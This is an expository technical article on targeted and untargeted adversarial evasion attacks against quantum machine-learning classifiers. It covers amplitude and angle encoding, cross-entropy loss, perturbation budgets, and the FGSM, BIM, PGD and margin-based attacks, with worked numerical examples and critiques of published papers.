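# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on quantum machine learning models

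## Quantum classifiers, loss functions and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a quantum machine learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the trained model misclassify it. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) trained a simulated quantum classifier to distinguish the handwritten digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. They then altered a 7 so slightly that it looks almost the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a 9. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, so a 1 or a 3 would also have counted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class the attacker chose in advance, in this case the 9.

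Adversarial attacks are older than quantum classifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) mentions attacks on spam filters from 2004 and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that stay close to the original but change the model's prediction. In the best-known case, an ordinary neural network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a little calculated noise. Quantum classifiers take different inputs and produce their answers differently, and both differences affect what an attacker can do.

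### Qubits and states

A quantum classifier is a trained quantum circuit that takes a quantum state as input. The simplest state is that of a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. It has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², so |α|² + |β|² = 1. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel when a circuit combines them.

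A state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Two qubits have four (for 00, 01, 10 and 11) and eight qubits have 256. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability of measuring that string. The tutorial *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) points out that beyond about 100 qubits the list of amplitudes becomes too long for a classical computer to record. An ordinary computer can easily simulate eight or ten qubits, and most of the research on attacks relies on such simulations.

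An experimenter cannot read the amplitudes off a real device. Each measurement returns one bit string and destroys the superposition, so the experimenter has to prepare and measure the same state many times and count the results.

### Turning an image into a state

An image must be encoded as a quantum state before the circuit can process it. Lu and colleagues used amplitude encoding, which stores the pixel values directly in the state's amplitudes. They shrank images from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, from 28 by 28 pixels to 16 by 16, so that the 256 pixels of each image matched the 256 amplitudes of an eight-qubit state. A full-size image has 784 pixels and would need ten qubits, with 240 of the 1,024 amplitudes set to zero.

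The pixel values need rescaling first, because their squares must sum to 1. For a four-pixel image with brightness values 3, 0, 4 and 0, dividing by √(3² + 4²) = 5 gives the amplitudes 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0, which fit in two qubits. A measurement at this point would return 00 with probability 0.36 and 10 with probability 0.64. The division also removes overall brightness, so an image twice as bright produces the same state.

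The alternative is angle encoding, in which each pixel sets the angle of a rotation. In Lu and colleagues' version, a pixel x between 0 and π/2 becomes the single-qubit state cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩. A black pixel gives |0⟩, a white one gives |1⟩, and a mid-grey one gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured. This state is easy to prepare, but the encoding takes one qubit per pixel, or 256 for the small digits, so Lu and colleagues left it out of their simulations. Usman (2025), in *Quantum Machine Learning*, writes that on real devices amplitude encoding saves qubits but needs very deep circuits, in which errors accumulate, while angle encoding keeps circuits shallow but needs more qubits than are available.

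A quantum classifier can process images with more pixels than it has qubits. Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*, encode 256 pixels in eight qubits by using the pixel values as rotation angles throughout the circuit. The circuit has 32 layers with three rotations per qubit, or 768 rotations in all, so every pixel enters three times. Park, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers*, instead use a classical layer to compress 784 pixels into 12 numbers, which serve as the angles for 12 qubits.

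The choice of encoding also affects robustness. *SoK* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compared amplitude and angle encoding in the same type of model. It found that amplitude encoding gave the highest accuracy on clean images, but that this accuracy collapsed under attack. Shallow circuits with angle encoding were much more robust. A result for one encoding therefore may not hold for the other.

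### From circuit to loss

A variational circuit follows the encoding. It is a sequence of quantum gates with adjustable angles, which play the same role as weights in a neural network. The gates are arranged in repeated layers. In the design of Lu and colleagues, each layer rotates every qubit by three trainable angles and then applies controlled-NOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1. The controlled-NOT gates create entanglement, so the state of one qubit can no longer be fully described without the others. Forty such layers on ten qubits have 1,200 trainable angles.

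A quantum classifier predicts a class by measuring a few output qubits. Two classes need one output qubit and four classes need two, because two qubits have four possible outcomes. For example, one can assign the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, in that order. The probability of each outcome is then the model's probability for that digit, and the model outputs the most probable digit. A simulator computes these probabilities exactly, but on hardware they are estimated from repeated runs. Park and colleagues ran each circuit 256 times, which gives a typical error of about 0.03 when the true probability is 0.41.

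Training needs a number that measures how bad an answer is. For this the correct label takes a "one-hot" form, a list with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. A 7 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). The cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σₖ aₖ ln gₖ,

where aₖ is the k-th entry of the label and gₖ is the model's probability for class k. All the terms with a zero drop out, so the loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In one of the images that Lu and colleagues attacked, a handwritten 1, the classifier began with a probability of about 0.41 for the correct digit. The loss was therefore −ln 0.41 ≈ 0.89. If the probability fell to 0.10, the loss would rise to 2.30. The same formula works for a wrong label: put the 1 in the place of the digit 3, and the loss measures how far the model is from answering "3". Targeted attacks depend on this.

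A quantum classifier can be nearly always right and still have a high loss. Wendlinger and Tscharke's model, which sorts images of four symbols, had a loss of about 1.388 before training, close to the ln 4 ≈ 1.386 expected from guessing evenly among four classes. After training, it classified 98% of 50 validation images correctly, but its loss had only fallen to about 1.00, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the correct class. This is partly because the model computes its probabilities from the average measurement results of four qubits, each between −1 and 1. It converts these scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With scores in this range, no class can get a probability above about 0.71, so the loss cannot go below 0.34. Raw loss values from differently built models are therefore not comparable.

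### Training and attacking

Training changes the circuit's angles but not the images. An optimiser computes how the average loss over the training images changes with each angle, then adjusts the angles slightly to lower it. Lu and colleagues trained their classifier this way on 20,000 images of the four digits and reached 91.6% accuracy on test images.

An attacker keeps the trained angles fixed and changes the image. An untargeted attack aims to raise the loss on the correct label, while a targeted attack aims to lower the loss on a chosen wrong label. In Wendlinger and Tscharke's code, the attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss and works backwards to its gradient, as in a training step, but takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while the basic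 iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small ones.

Computing gradients takes little compute in a simulator. On a quantum processor, gradients are usually computed with the parameter-shift rule, which runs the circuit twice for each angle, once with the angle increased by a quarter turn and once with it decreased by a quarter turn, and takes half the difference between the two measured averages. Park and colleagues note that N angles therefore require 2N circuit executions per step, which makes training on hardware impractical for all but the smallest circuits. An attacker who wants gradients from the device faces a similar computational burden.

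### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change the input without limit could trivially succeed by replacing the 7 with a picture of a 9. The attacker therefore works within a perturbation budget, written ε, and an attack's result means little unless we know what ε measures.

Attacks on images usually limit the largest change to any single pixel. Wendlinger and Tscharke set this limit, ε, to 0.1, a tenth of the range from black (0) to white (1), and every pixel may change by that much at once. Another choice is to limit the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If all 256 pixels change by 0.1, that length is 1.6, so an ε of 0.1 allows much larger changes under the first definition than under the second.

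The usual measure for quantum states is fidelity, the overlap between two states. For two lists of real amplitudes, it is the square of the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Identical states have fidelity 1, and states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty have fidelity 0. Raising the second pixel of the earlier toy image from 3, 0, 4, 0 to 3, 1, 4, 0 gives a fidelity of 25/26, or about 0.96, between the old and new states. A fidelity budget requires a fidelity of at least 1 − ε, which means an infidelity of at most ε.

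Attacks with the same maximum pixel change can produce different fidelities. If a 16 by 16 digit has 40 white pixels on a black background and the attacker raises every black pixel by 0.1, the fidelity under amplitude encoding is 0.95. If a thinner stroke fills only 10 pixels, the same change to the background gives a fidelity of 0.80. Dimming the whole image by a tenth also changes pixels by up to 0.1, but the fidelity stays at exactly 1 because the encoding discards overall brightness.

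Applying the same quantum gates to two states leaves the fidelity between them unchanged. An amplitude-encoded image and its altered copy therefore have the same overlap after the circuit as before it, and the circuit's angles only determine how much of their difference reaches the output qubits. The overlap can change in a model like Wendlinger and Tscharke's, which encodes pixel values throughout the circuit.

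Where the attacker makes the change also matters. Lu and colleagues argue that it is enough to study changes to the input state, since any change to the pixels also changes that state. But some changes to the state can't be made by editing pixels, because ordinary pixel values are never negative or complex. An attacker who can only edit the image file therefore has fewer options than one who can act on the qubits after encoding, and the success of attacks on the state overstates what the image editor could do.

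### Access and timing

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, including its trained parameters, and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers would know this much, but NIST studies this case because it tests a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's interior and at most can submit inputs and see the outputs. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds altered images on a substitute model and then tries them on the real one. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of an insider at a quantum cloud provider who knows how a customer encodes data but not the circuit that classifies it.

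Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack happens after training, at test time, when the attacker can change only the model's input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself during training. The 7 misclassified as a 9 is an example of evasion, which is also the focus of most work on attacks against quantum classifiers.

### The size of current models

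These classifiers are still very small. Among the attack studies that Razavi-Far and colleagues tabulate, those that report a qubit count use at most 16. The studies typically use simulation and simple data such as MNIST. Simulating noise takes more computation because the simulator must track 4ⁿ numbers for n qubits instead of 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 numbers at 8 qubits and about a trillion at 20. *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators* (2026), which tests models on simulators that imitate the noise of real devices, projects its computing requirements only up to 8 qubits. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) reports attacks on classifiers with up to 20 qubits, run on actual hardware.

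Park and colleagues tested a 12-qubit classifier for all ten MNIST digits on a 127-qubit IBM processor, without any attacker. Average accuracy was between 74% and 77% on sets of 75 test images, against 79% in noiseless simulation and 82% for a classical network of about the same size. Only 15 of the model's 9,565 trainable parameters were in the quantum circuit. With so few test images, one image changes accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between these figures are not meaningful, but the quantum circuit clearly brought no advantage. Training on the device did not help measurably either, and Park and colleagues recommend training on a simulator and using the hardware only to classify.

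Most earlier hardware experiments reportedly used only two classes. This seriously limits comparisons between targeted and untargeted attacks, because a two-class model has only one wrong class for each input, so every successful untargeted attack is also a successful targeted one.

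## Theory: the two attack goals as optimisation problems

Targeted and untargeted attacks both search the allowed changes to an input for the one that scores best, but they score changes differently.

Lu and colleagues describe a change as an operation U that acts on the encoded state |ψ⟩ before it enters the circuit. The attacker can choose any U from an allowed set Δ, which contains operations close to the identity (the operation that does nothing). An untargeted attack solves

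maximise L(U|ψ⟩, a) over all U in Δ,

where a is the correct label in one-hot form. A targeted attack solves

minimise L(U|ψ⟩, a⁽ᵗ⁾) over all U in Δ,

where a⁽ᵗ⁾ is the label of the chosen wrong class t. Write g_c for the model's probability for the correct class and g_t for its probability for the chosen one. The cross-entropy losses are then −ln g_c and −ln g_t, so the untargeted attacker makes g_c as small as possible and the targeted attacker makes g_t as large as possible. Li and Deng (2021), in *Recent advances for quantum classifiers*, state the two goals in this way.

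An attack's success depends on the class that the model outputs, but neither objective contains that class. In *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning*, Khatun and Usman (2025) count an untargeted attack as successful when the output for the altered input, f(x′), differs from the output for the original input, f(x), and a targeted attack as successful when f(x′) is the chosen label. The output class stays constant almost everywhere and jumps at decision boundaries, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers optimise the loss instead because it changes smoothly.

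Khatun and Usman's untargeted condition compares the new output with the old one, not with the correct label. If the model misclassified the original image, a change that corrected the error would count as a successful attack. Experimenters can avoid this by attacking only images that the model classifies correctly.

### Where the objectives come from

The targeted form came first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues chose a label l and looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network label x + r as l, keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the first term keeps the change small and the second favours the label l. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they then searched for the constant c that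 gives the smallest successful change. In one set of examples, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. The 2013 paper's abstract, however, describes the method as maximising the network's prediction error, which sounds like an untargeted attack.

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and minimised the size of the change, while Lu and colleagues fixed the allowed changes and optimised the loss. The two forms are closely linked, because a change within the budget ε can produce the label t exactly when the smallest change that produces t is at most ε in size.

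Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted a faster method and introduced FGSM. It changes the input by

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the training loss, θ stands for the model's parameters and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. They describe y as the "targets" associated with x, but this is a common name for training labels. The step raises the loss on the correct label, so the attack is untargeted.

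Research on face recognition calls untargeted attacks "dodging" and targeted attacks "impersonation". Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, designed eyeglasses that make a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer. Dodging succeeds if the system takes the wearer for anyone else, while impersonation requires the system to take the wearer for one particular person. Lu and colleagues make the same comparison, with the example of someone who wants to unlock another person's phone.

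### Untargeted attacks are never harder

Any change that produces a chosen wrong class also succeeds as an untargeted attack. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) therefore treats both attacks as targeted attacks with a set of acceptable labels. The set contains one label in a targeted attack and every incorrect label in an untargeted one.

Let r(t) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model output class t. The smallest change that causes any error is then

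r(untargeted) = the smallest r(t) over all wrong classes t.

Suppose that a handwritten 7 needs a change of 0.05 to be classified as a 9, 0.08 to be classified as a 1 and 0.12 to be classified as a 3. The smallest change that achieves the untargeted goal is 0.05. With a budget of 0.10, an ideal attacker can get the 7 classified as a 9 or a 1, but not as a 3. The extra difficulty of a targeted attack therefore depends on the target, and is zero if the target is the nearest wrong class.

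This holds for every model, every measure of size and every allowed set. For example, Lu and colleagues also consider a smaller set Δ, in which the attacker can only act on each qubit separately. Both attacks may then need larger changes, but the untargeted attack still can't be harder than the targeted one.

This result applies to ideal attacks, but real attackers use approximate searches. A search that raises the loss on the correct label can miss an error that a search for a particular class finds. If a targeted attack causes more errors than an untargeted one in an experiment, this does not contradict the theory, because the untargeted search failed to find changes that were available to it.

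### With two classes the goals coincide

If there are only two classes, the chosen wrong class has probability g_t = 1 − g_c. The untargeted attacker maximises −ln g_c, and the targeted attacker minimises −ln(1 − g_c). Both do this by making g_c as small as possible, so the same change is optimal for both.

Their gradient steps also point the same way:

- The step that raises the correct-label loss follows −∇g_c / g_c.
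- The step that lowers the chosen-label loss follows −∇g_c / (1 − g_c).

The two gradients differ only in length. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the targeted gradient is nine times as long as the untargeted one. FGSM uses only the sign of each component, so it makes the same change to the input with either loss. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would take larger steps at first with the targeted loss, but in the same direction.

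The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears for a classifier with one output qubit, because its two probabilities always sum to 1. Lu and colleagues write that the distinction "blurs" with two classes, which is too cautious for this classifier. In a classical example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple linear model, to tell 3s from 7s. For this model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the pixel limit. With a limit of 0.25 per pixel, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Every error turned a 3 into a 7 or a 7 into a 3, so the untargeted attack was also a targeted one.

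### More classes: lowering one probability or raising another

With K classes, the correct class has the probability g_c = 1 − Σ g_j, where the sum runs over the wrong classes j. The gradient of the untargeted loss is therefore

∇L = (1/g_c) Σ ∇g_j.

A small step along it raises the total probability of the wrong classes. It doesn't matter to the loss how they share that total.

Suppose a model assigns an image of a 7 probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.25 for the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. One change to the image lowers the probability of 7 by 0.13 and divides that amount equally among the other digits. The probabilities become about 0.14, 0.19, 0.37 and 0.29, and the model still outputs 7. Another change moves the whole 0.13 to 9, which rises to 0.38, and the model outputs 9. The loss on the correct label is 0.99 in both cases, but only the second change causes an error.

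Similarly, the targeted loss can fall without the model outputting the target label. An attacker could raise the probability of 9 from 0.25 to 0.38 by taking probability from 1 and 3, leaving 0.04, 0.08, 0.50 and 0.38. The loss on the label 9 is then 0.97, the same as after the successful change, but the model still outputs 7.

There is another way to write the untargeted gradient that shows where it tends to lead. Define the margin of a wrong class j as m_j = ln g_j − ln g_c. It is negative while the correct class is ahead of j and positive once j has overtaken it. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the untargeted loss equals ln(1 + Σ exp(m_j)), and its gradient is

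∇L = Σ g_j ∇m_j.

An untargeted step is thus a mixture of steps towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, the 9 has half of the total weight, because its probability of 0.25 is half of the wrong digits' total of 0.50. The weighting favours the runner-up, and this bias can grow over repeated steps, since a class that gains probability also gains weight. But the runner-up is not necessarily the easiest class to reach, because the model might be much more sensitive to changes that favour the 3.

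A step that mixes several directions may also make less progress towards each class than a step aimed at that class alone. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with several classes, one change usually can't align with the weights of every class at once.

### High loss without an error

For some values of the loss, it is possible to tell whether the model is right without looking at the other classes. If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, the wrong classes share less than 1/2 and none of them can overtake it. If it has a probability below 1/K, the wrong classes share more than (K − 1)/K. At least one of the K − 1 wrong classes must then have more than 1/K, so the model is wrong. In terms of the loss:

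- A loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct answer.
- A loss above ln K guarantees an error.
- Between these values, the answer depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability.

With two classes the thresholds are equal, so the loss always shows whether the attack has succeeded, except in an exact tie. With four classes the loss is inconclusive between 0.69 and 1.39, and with ten between 0.69 and 2.30. The same thresholds apply in reverse to a targeted attack, where a loss below ln 2 on the chosen label guarantees that the model outputs that label, and a loss above ln K guarantees that it doesn't.

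*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to show that maximising the loss can be the wrong way to look for errors. In its ten-class example, one available change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. The model is still right, with a loss of 2.21. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. If these are the only two options, an attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first and concludes that the model is robust.

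Robey and colleagues add that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large without any misclassification, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the point. For cross-entropy, this can happen only if the number of classes K grows, because the loss on a correctly classified input can't exceed ln K, which is 1.39 for four classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The problem is therefore more limited for today's small quantum classifiers than for large image models.

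Wendlinger and Tscharke's trained four-class model had an average loss of about 1.00 on clean images, already in the range where an image's loss does not determine whether the model classified it correctly. If an attack raised the average to 1.3, say, that would not show how many answers had changed. Even an average above ln 4 would only prove that the model got at least one image wrong, because a few very high losses can pull up the average.

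The upper threshold also assumes that the class probabilities sum to 1, which isn't true of every quantum classifier. Ten classes need four output qubits, which have 16 possible outcomes, so six outcomes correspond to no class. Suppose the correct digit has a probability of 0.08, the nine wrong digits have 0.05 each and the unused outcomes share the remaining 0.47. The loss is 2.53, above ln 10, but the correct digit is still the most probable of the ten. An attacker could raise the loss in such a model by moving probability into the unused outcomes. Dividing each class probability by the total for the ten classes restores the threshold.

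### Margin and least-likely-class objectives

Robey and colleagues solve this by maximising the margin instead of the loss. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the allowed change that maximises m_j, then keeps the change with the largest margin across all wrong classes. If that margin is positive, the change causes an error; otherwise, no allowed change makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. They prove this for classical classifiers using the scores before softmax, but the proof relies only on comparisons between classes, so it also works with the log-probabilities of a quantum classifier.

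The margin combines the two objectives of Lu and colleagues. It equals the loss on the correct label minus the loss on the wrong label j, so the attacker raises the first loss while lowering the second. The method also turns an untargeted attack into K − 1 targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, which applies the rule for smallest changes in practice. For a four-class quantum classifier, the attacker would need three searches instead of one.

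Robey and colleagues tested their method, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found a modest benefit. They trained an ordinary neural network to resist PGD attacks. The network's best version kept an accuracy of 45.9% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6% under BETA with 10 steps for each of nine targets. BETA therefore used 90 steps in total, and the extra computation may explain part of the difference. On the network's final version, BETA was slightly weaker than PGD, with a remaining accuracy of 40.2% under BETA and 39.5% under PGD.

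On nine published robust models, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses more steps and several restarts. But BETA's guarantee requires the attacker to find the true maximum for each class. A gradient search on a complicated model may not find it, so a failed BETA attack does not prove that the model is robust.

A positive margin of the chosen class t over the correct class guarantees an error, but the model may still output a class other than t. If the correct class has a probability of 0.25, the chosen class 0.30 and a third class 0.45, the margin is positive but the model outputs the third class. The margin for a targeted attack should therefore be ln g_t minus the largest ln g_j among all the other classes, including the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model outputs t.

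The least-likely-class objective is a targeted attack in which the attacker picks the class with the lowest probability on the clean image and minimises the loss on that label. This is useful when a model has many similar classes. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog may only change the prediction to another breed, while an attack aimed at the least likely class has to cause a more drastic mistake. Probability is only a rough guide to how hard a class is to reach. In the earlier example, a 1 with a probability of 0.10 might need a smaller change than a 3 with 0.15.

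### Three meanings of "targeted"

In the sense used so far, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses the output. The literature also uses the word in two other ways.

*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) uses "targeted attacks" to mean PGD and FGSM, contrasting these deliberate changes with random ones. It plots the accuracy of a classical network on handwritten digits under PGD, FGSM and random changes of the same maximum size. The network withstands the random changes, but PGD and FGSM fool it. The plot shows only accuracy, not whether the attacks produced a chosen output.

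Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable, while much smaller crafted changes brought accuracy to zero. Targeted and untargeted attacks both use crafted changes, so the comparison with noise can't show how the two differ.

"Targeted" can also refer to the inputs. In work on tampered circuits, including the backdoor attack QDoor, a targeted attack can be one that lowers the model's accuracy on a single class. In a table with a row for each true class and a column for each output, an attacker who wants every digit read as a 9 chooses a column, one who wants 7s misread in any way chooses a row, and one who wants 7s read as 9s chooses both. An attack on one row is still untargeted in Lu and colleagues' sense if any wrong output will do.

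When the wording is unclear, the formula usually shows whether an attack is targeted. An attack is untargeted if it adds the gradient of the loss on the correct label, and targeted if it subtracts the gradient of the loss on another label. For example, Khatun and Usman use y for the attacker's chosen label when they define targeted attacks, but for the true label in their FGSM formula, which is untargeted because it adds the gradient.

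### Remaining accuracy and target hit rate

Remaining accuracy is the natural measure of an untargeted attack, because every wrong answer counts as a success. It can't measure the success of a targeted attack, because it doesn't distinguish the attacker's chosen label from other wrong answers. Suppose an attacker wants a model to read 100 images of 1s, 3s and 7s as 9s. If the model misreads all 100 but reads only 40 as 9s, the remaining accuracy is 0%, which looks like complete success, but the target hit rate is 40%.

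On images from outside the target class, the target hit rate can be anything from zero to 100% minus the remaining accuracy. Lu and colleagues report remaining accuracy for their targeted attacks, and they take an accuracy of zero to mean that the classifier assigned every image to the chosen digit. But with four classes, the classifier could have assigned some images to other wrong digits.

Three details affect how to read a target hit rate:

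- **Images of the target class.** They don't belong in the test, since the model should output that class anyway. In a test set with equal numbers of four digits, a perfect attack aimed at the 9 would leave 25% accuracy just from the real 9s. Lu and colleagues leave such images out when they plot accuracy against fidelity.
- **Existing errors.** A model may already read some clean 7s as 9s. Testing only images that it first classifies correctly removes these from the count.
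- **Hits by chance.** If an untargeted attack on a four-class model spreads its errors evenly, a third of them fall on any given wrong class. A targeted attack shows control over the output only if it hits the chosen class more often than an untargeted attack does with the same budget.

Razavi-Far and colleagues recommend that studies report an attack success rate together with a clear limit on the perturbation. For a targeted attack, this rate is informative only if "success" means that the model predicts the chosen class. On a quantum processor, the rate also depends on how many times the experimenter repeats the measurement. With 256 runs per image, as in Park and colleagues' hardware tests, a lead of 0.01 for the chosen class is well within the measurement error, so the same altered image could succeed in one test and fail in the next.

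## Theory: how maximising the loss moves an input across a decision boundary

An attack succeeds when it moves an input across a decision boundary, where the model's two most probable classes tie. With amplitude encoding, these boundaries have a simple mathematical form, so in a small example one can calculate exactly where each attack crosses them.

### Decision boundaries as quadratic forms

Let x be the list of amplitudes that encodes an image, with squares that sum to 1. The trained circuit multiplies x by a fixed matrix V. Each entry of the result is the amplitude of one measurement outcome, so the probability of class c is the sum of the squared sizes of the entries that belong to c. Multiplying this out gives

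P(c) = x†M⁽ᶜ⁾x,

where x† is x written as a row with complex conjugates, and the matrix M⁽ᶜ⁾ depends only on the circuit. Anil, Vinod and Narayan (2024), in *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, prove this as a lemma. The expression is a quadratic form, which means that every term is a constant times two entries of x. The boundary between classes c and t therefore lies where two quadratic forms are equal:

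x†M⁽ᶜ⁾x = x†M⁽ᵗ⁾x.

If a model directly measures a single qubit with real amplitudes x₁ and x₂, the class probabilities are x₁² and x₂², and the decision boundary is where x₁ = x₂ or x₁ = −x₂. If the circuit first applies a Hadamard gate, which mixes the two amplitudes equally, the probabilities become (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₁ − x₂)²/2, so the boundary is where x₁ or x₂ is zero. The gate moves the boundary, but the boundary is still quadratic, however many layers the circuit has.

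Models that encode pixels as rotation angles can have more complicated decision boundaries. In Wendlinger and Tscharke's circuit, for example, the measured averages are sums of sines and cosines of the pixel values.

### A three-amplitude example

Suppose a model directly measures a state with amplitudes (0.700, 0.600, 0.387), one for each of the classes A, B and C. Two qubits can hold this state, with the fourth amplitude set to zero. The class probabilities are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. The correct class is A, and the loss is −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71.

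The attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each amplitude. Changing one amplitude breaks the rule that the squares sum to 1, so the loss has to include the rescaling:

L = −ln [x_A² / (x_A² + x_B² + x_C²)].

At the starting state, its derivatives are:

- for A, 2x_A − 2/x_A = −1.457
- for B, 2x_B = 1.200
- for C, 2x_C = 0.775

The loss rises when the amplitude of A falls or when either of the other amplitudes rises. For any circuit with real input amplitudes, the corresponding formula is 2x − 2M⁽ᶜ⁾x/P(c), where c is the correct class and M⁽ᶜ⁾ is taken as real and symmetric.

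### FGSM, line by line

Lu and colleagues list FGSM for a quantum classifier as follows:

1. Run the state through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss on the correct label.
2. For each amplitude, take the sign of its gradient and multiply it by ε.
3. Add the result to the amplitude.
4. Return the changed input, rescaled if necessary so that the squares sum to 1.

In the example the signs are −, + and +, so the amplitudes before rescaling are

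(0.700 − ε, 0.600 + ε, 0.387 + ε).

A and B tie at ε = 0.05, where the amplitudes are (0.650, 0.650, 0.437). Their squares sum to 1.036, so dividing each amplitude by √1.036 normalises them to (0.639, 0.639, 0.430). With any larger step the model outputs B. It never outputs C, because B starts 0.213 ahead of C and the step adds the same amount to both.

Rescaling divides every amplitude by the same number, so it can't change which class is most probable, but it does change the size of the perturbation. A's amplitude has fallen from 0.700 to 0.639, a change of 0.061, although the step was only 0.05. In this version of FGSM, ε limits the step but not the distance between the original and final states.

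The size of the attack also depends on whether the gradient accounts for the rescaling. If the attacker differentiates −ln x_A² alone, B and C have zero gradient, so FGSM only lowers A. ε must then reach 0.10 before A and B tie, twice the earlier value. Despite the larger ε, this attack changes the quantum state less. After rescaling, its infidelity at the tie is 0.0059, compared with 0.0070 when the gradient includes the rescaling.

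### BIM and PGD

BIM divides the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T. In Lu and colleagues' version, each step computes the gradient at the current state, adds α times its sign to every amplitude and rescales the state. With ε = 0.05 and five steps of 0.01, the example reaches (0.651, 0.631, 0.422) after the fourth step and (0.638, 0.639, 0.430) after the fifth, when the model outputs B. With the same ε, FGSM only produces a tie. BIM gets slightly further because each rescaling narrows the gap between A and B.

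The gradient has the same signs in every round here, so recomputing it gains almost nothing. Recomputing helps when the signs change between rounds, as they can in a circuit that mixes the amplitudes.

The rescaling that Lu and colleagues call a projection makes the state valid but doesn't keep it close to the original. The number and size of the steps limit how far the state moves. The reported step sizes are hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. Changing all 256 amplitudes of a digit by 0.1 is a change of length 1.6, while the state itself has length 1. A single such step would greatly reduce the fidelity, yet they report an average fidelity of 0.94 after three BIM steps of size 0.1 on the four-digit classifier. This suggests that their code scaled the steps differently.

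PGD adds a projection that does enforce the budget. *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) gives the update as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj[x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL)],

where Proj moves any component that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Wendlinger and Tscharke implement it in a few lines of code:

1. Start with a change of zero for every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the correct label with respect to the pixels of the changed image.
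3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to the change.
4. Clip the change to between −ε and ε, and return to line 2.

The code takes ten steps of 0.01, which together can't move a pixel by more than the limit of 0.1. The clipping in line 4 therefore has no effect, and the attack is the same as BIM. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit, but this version does not. It also has no rescaling line, because the pixels enter the circuit as rotation angles and any angle gives a valid state.

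With amplitude encoding, clipping and rescaling can conflict, because rescaling can push an amplitude that was within ε of its original value outside that range, as happened with A in the FGSM example. An attacker who edits the image file avoids this problem by clipping the pixels and letting the encoder rescale them. If the budget is set in terms of fidelity, the attacker can instead take a state that has moved too far and rotate it back towards the original until the fidelity reaches 1 − ε.

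### A minus sign in the literature

The 2026 survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues prints the PGD step as

ρₖ₊₁ = Π(ρₖ − α∇ℓ(ρₖ)),

where ρ is a quantum state in matrix form, ℓ is the loss and Π brings the state back within the budget. Subtracting the gradient lowers the loss. If ℓ is the loss on the correct label, this makes the model more confident in the correct answer. In the three-amplitude example, FGSM with a minus sign and a step of 0.05 raises the probability of A from 0.49 to 0.57.

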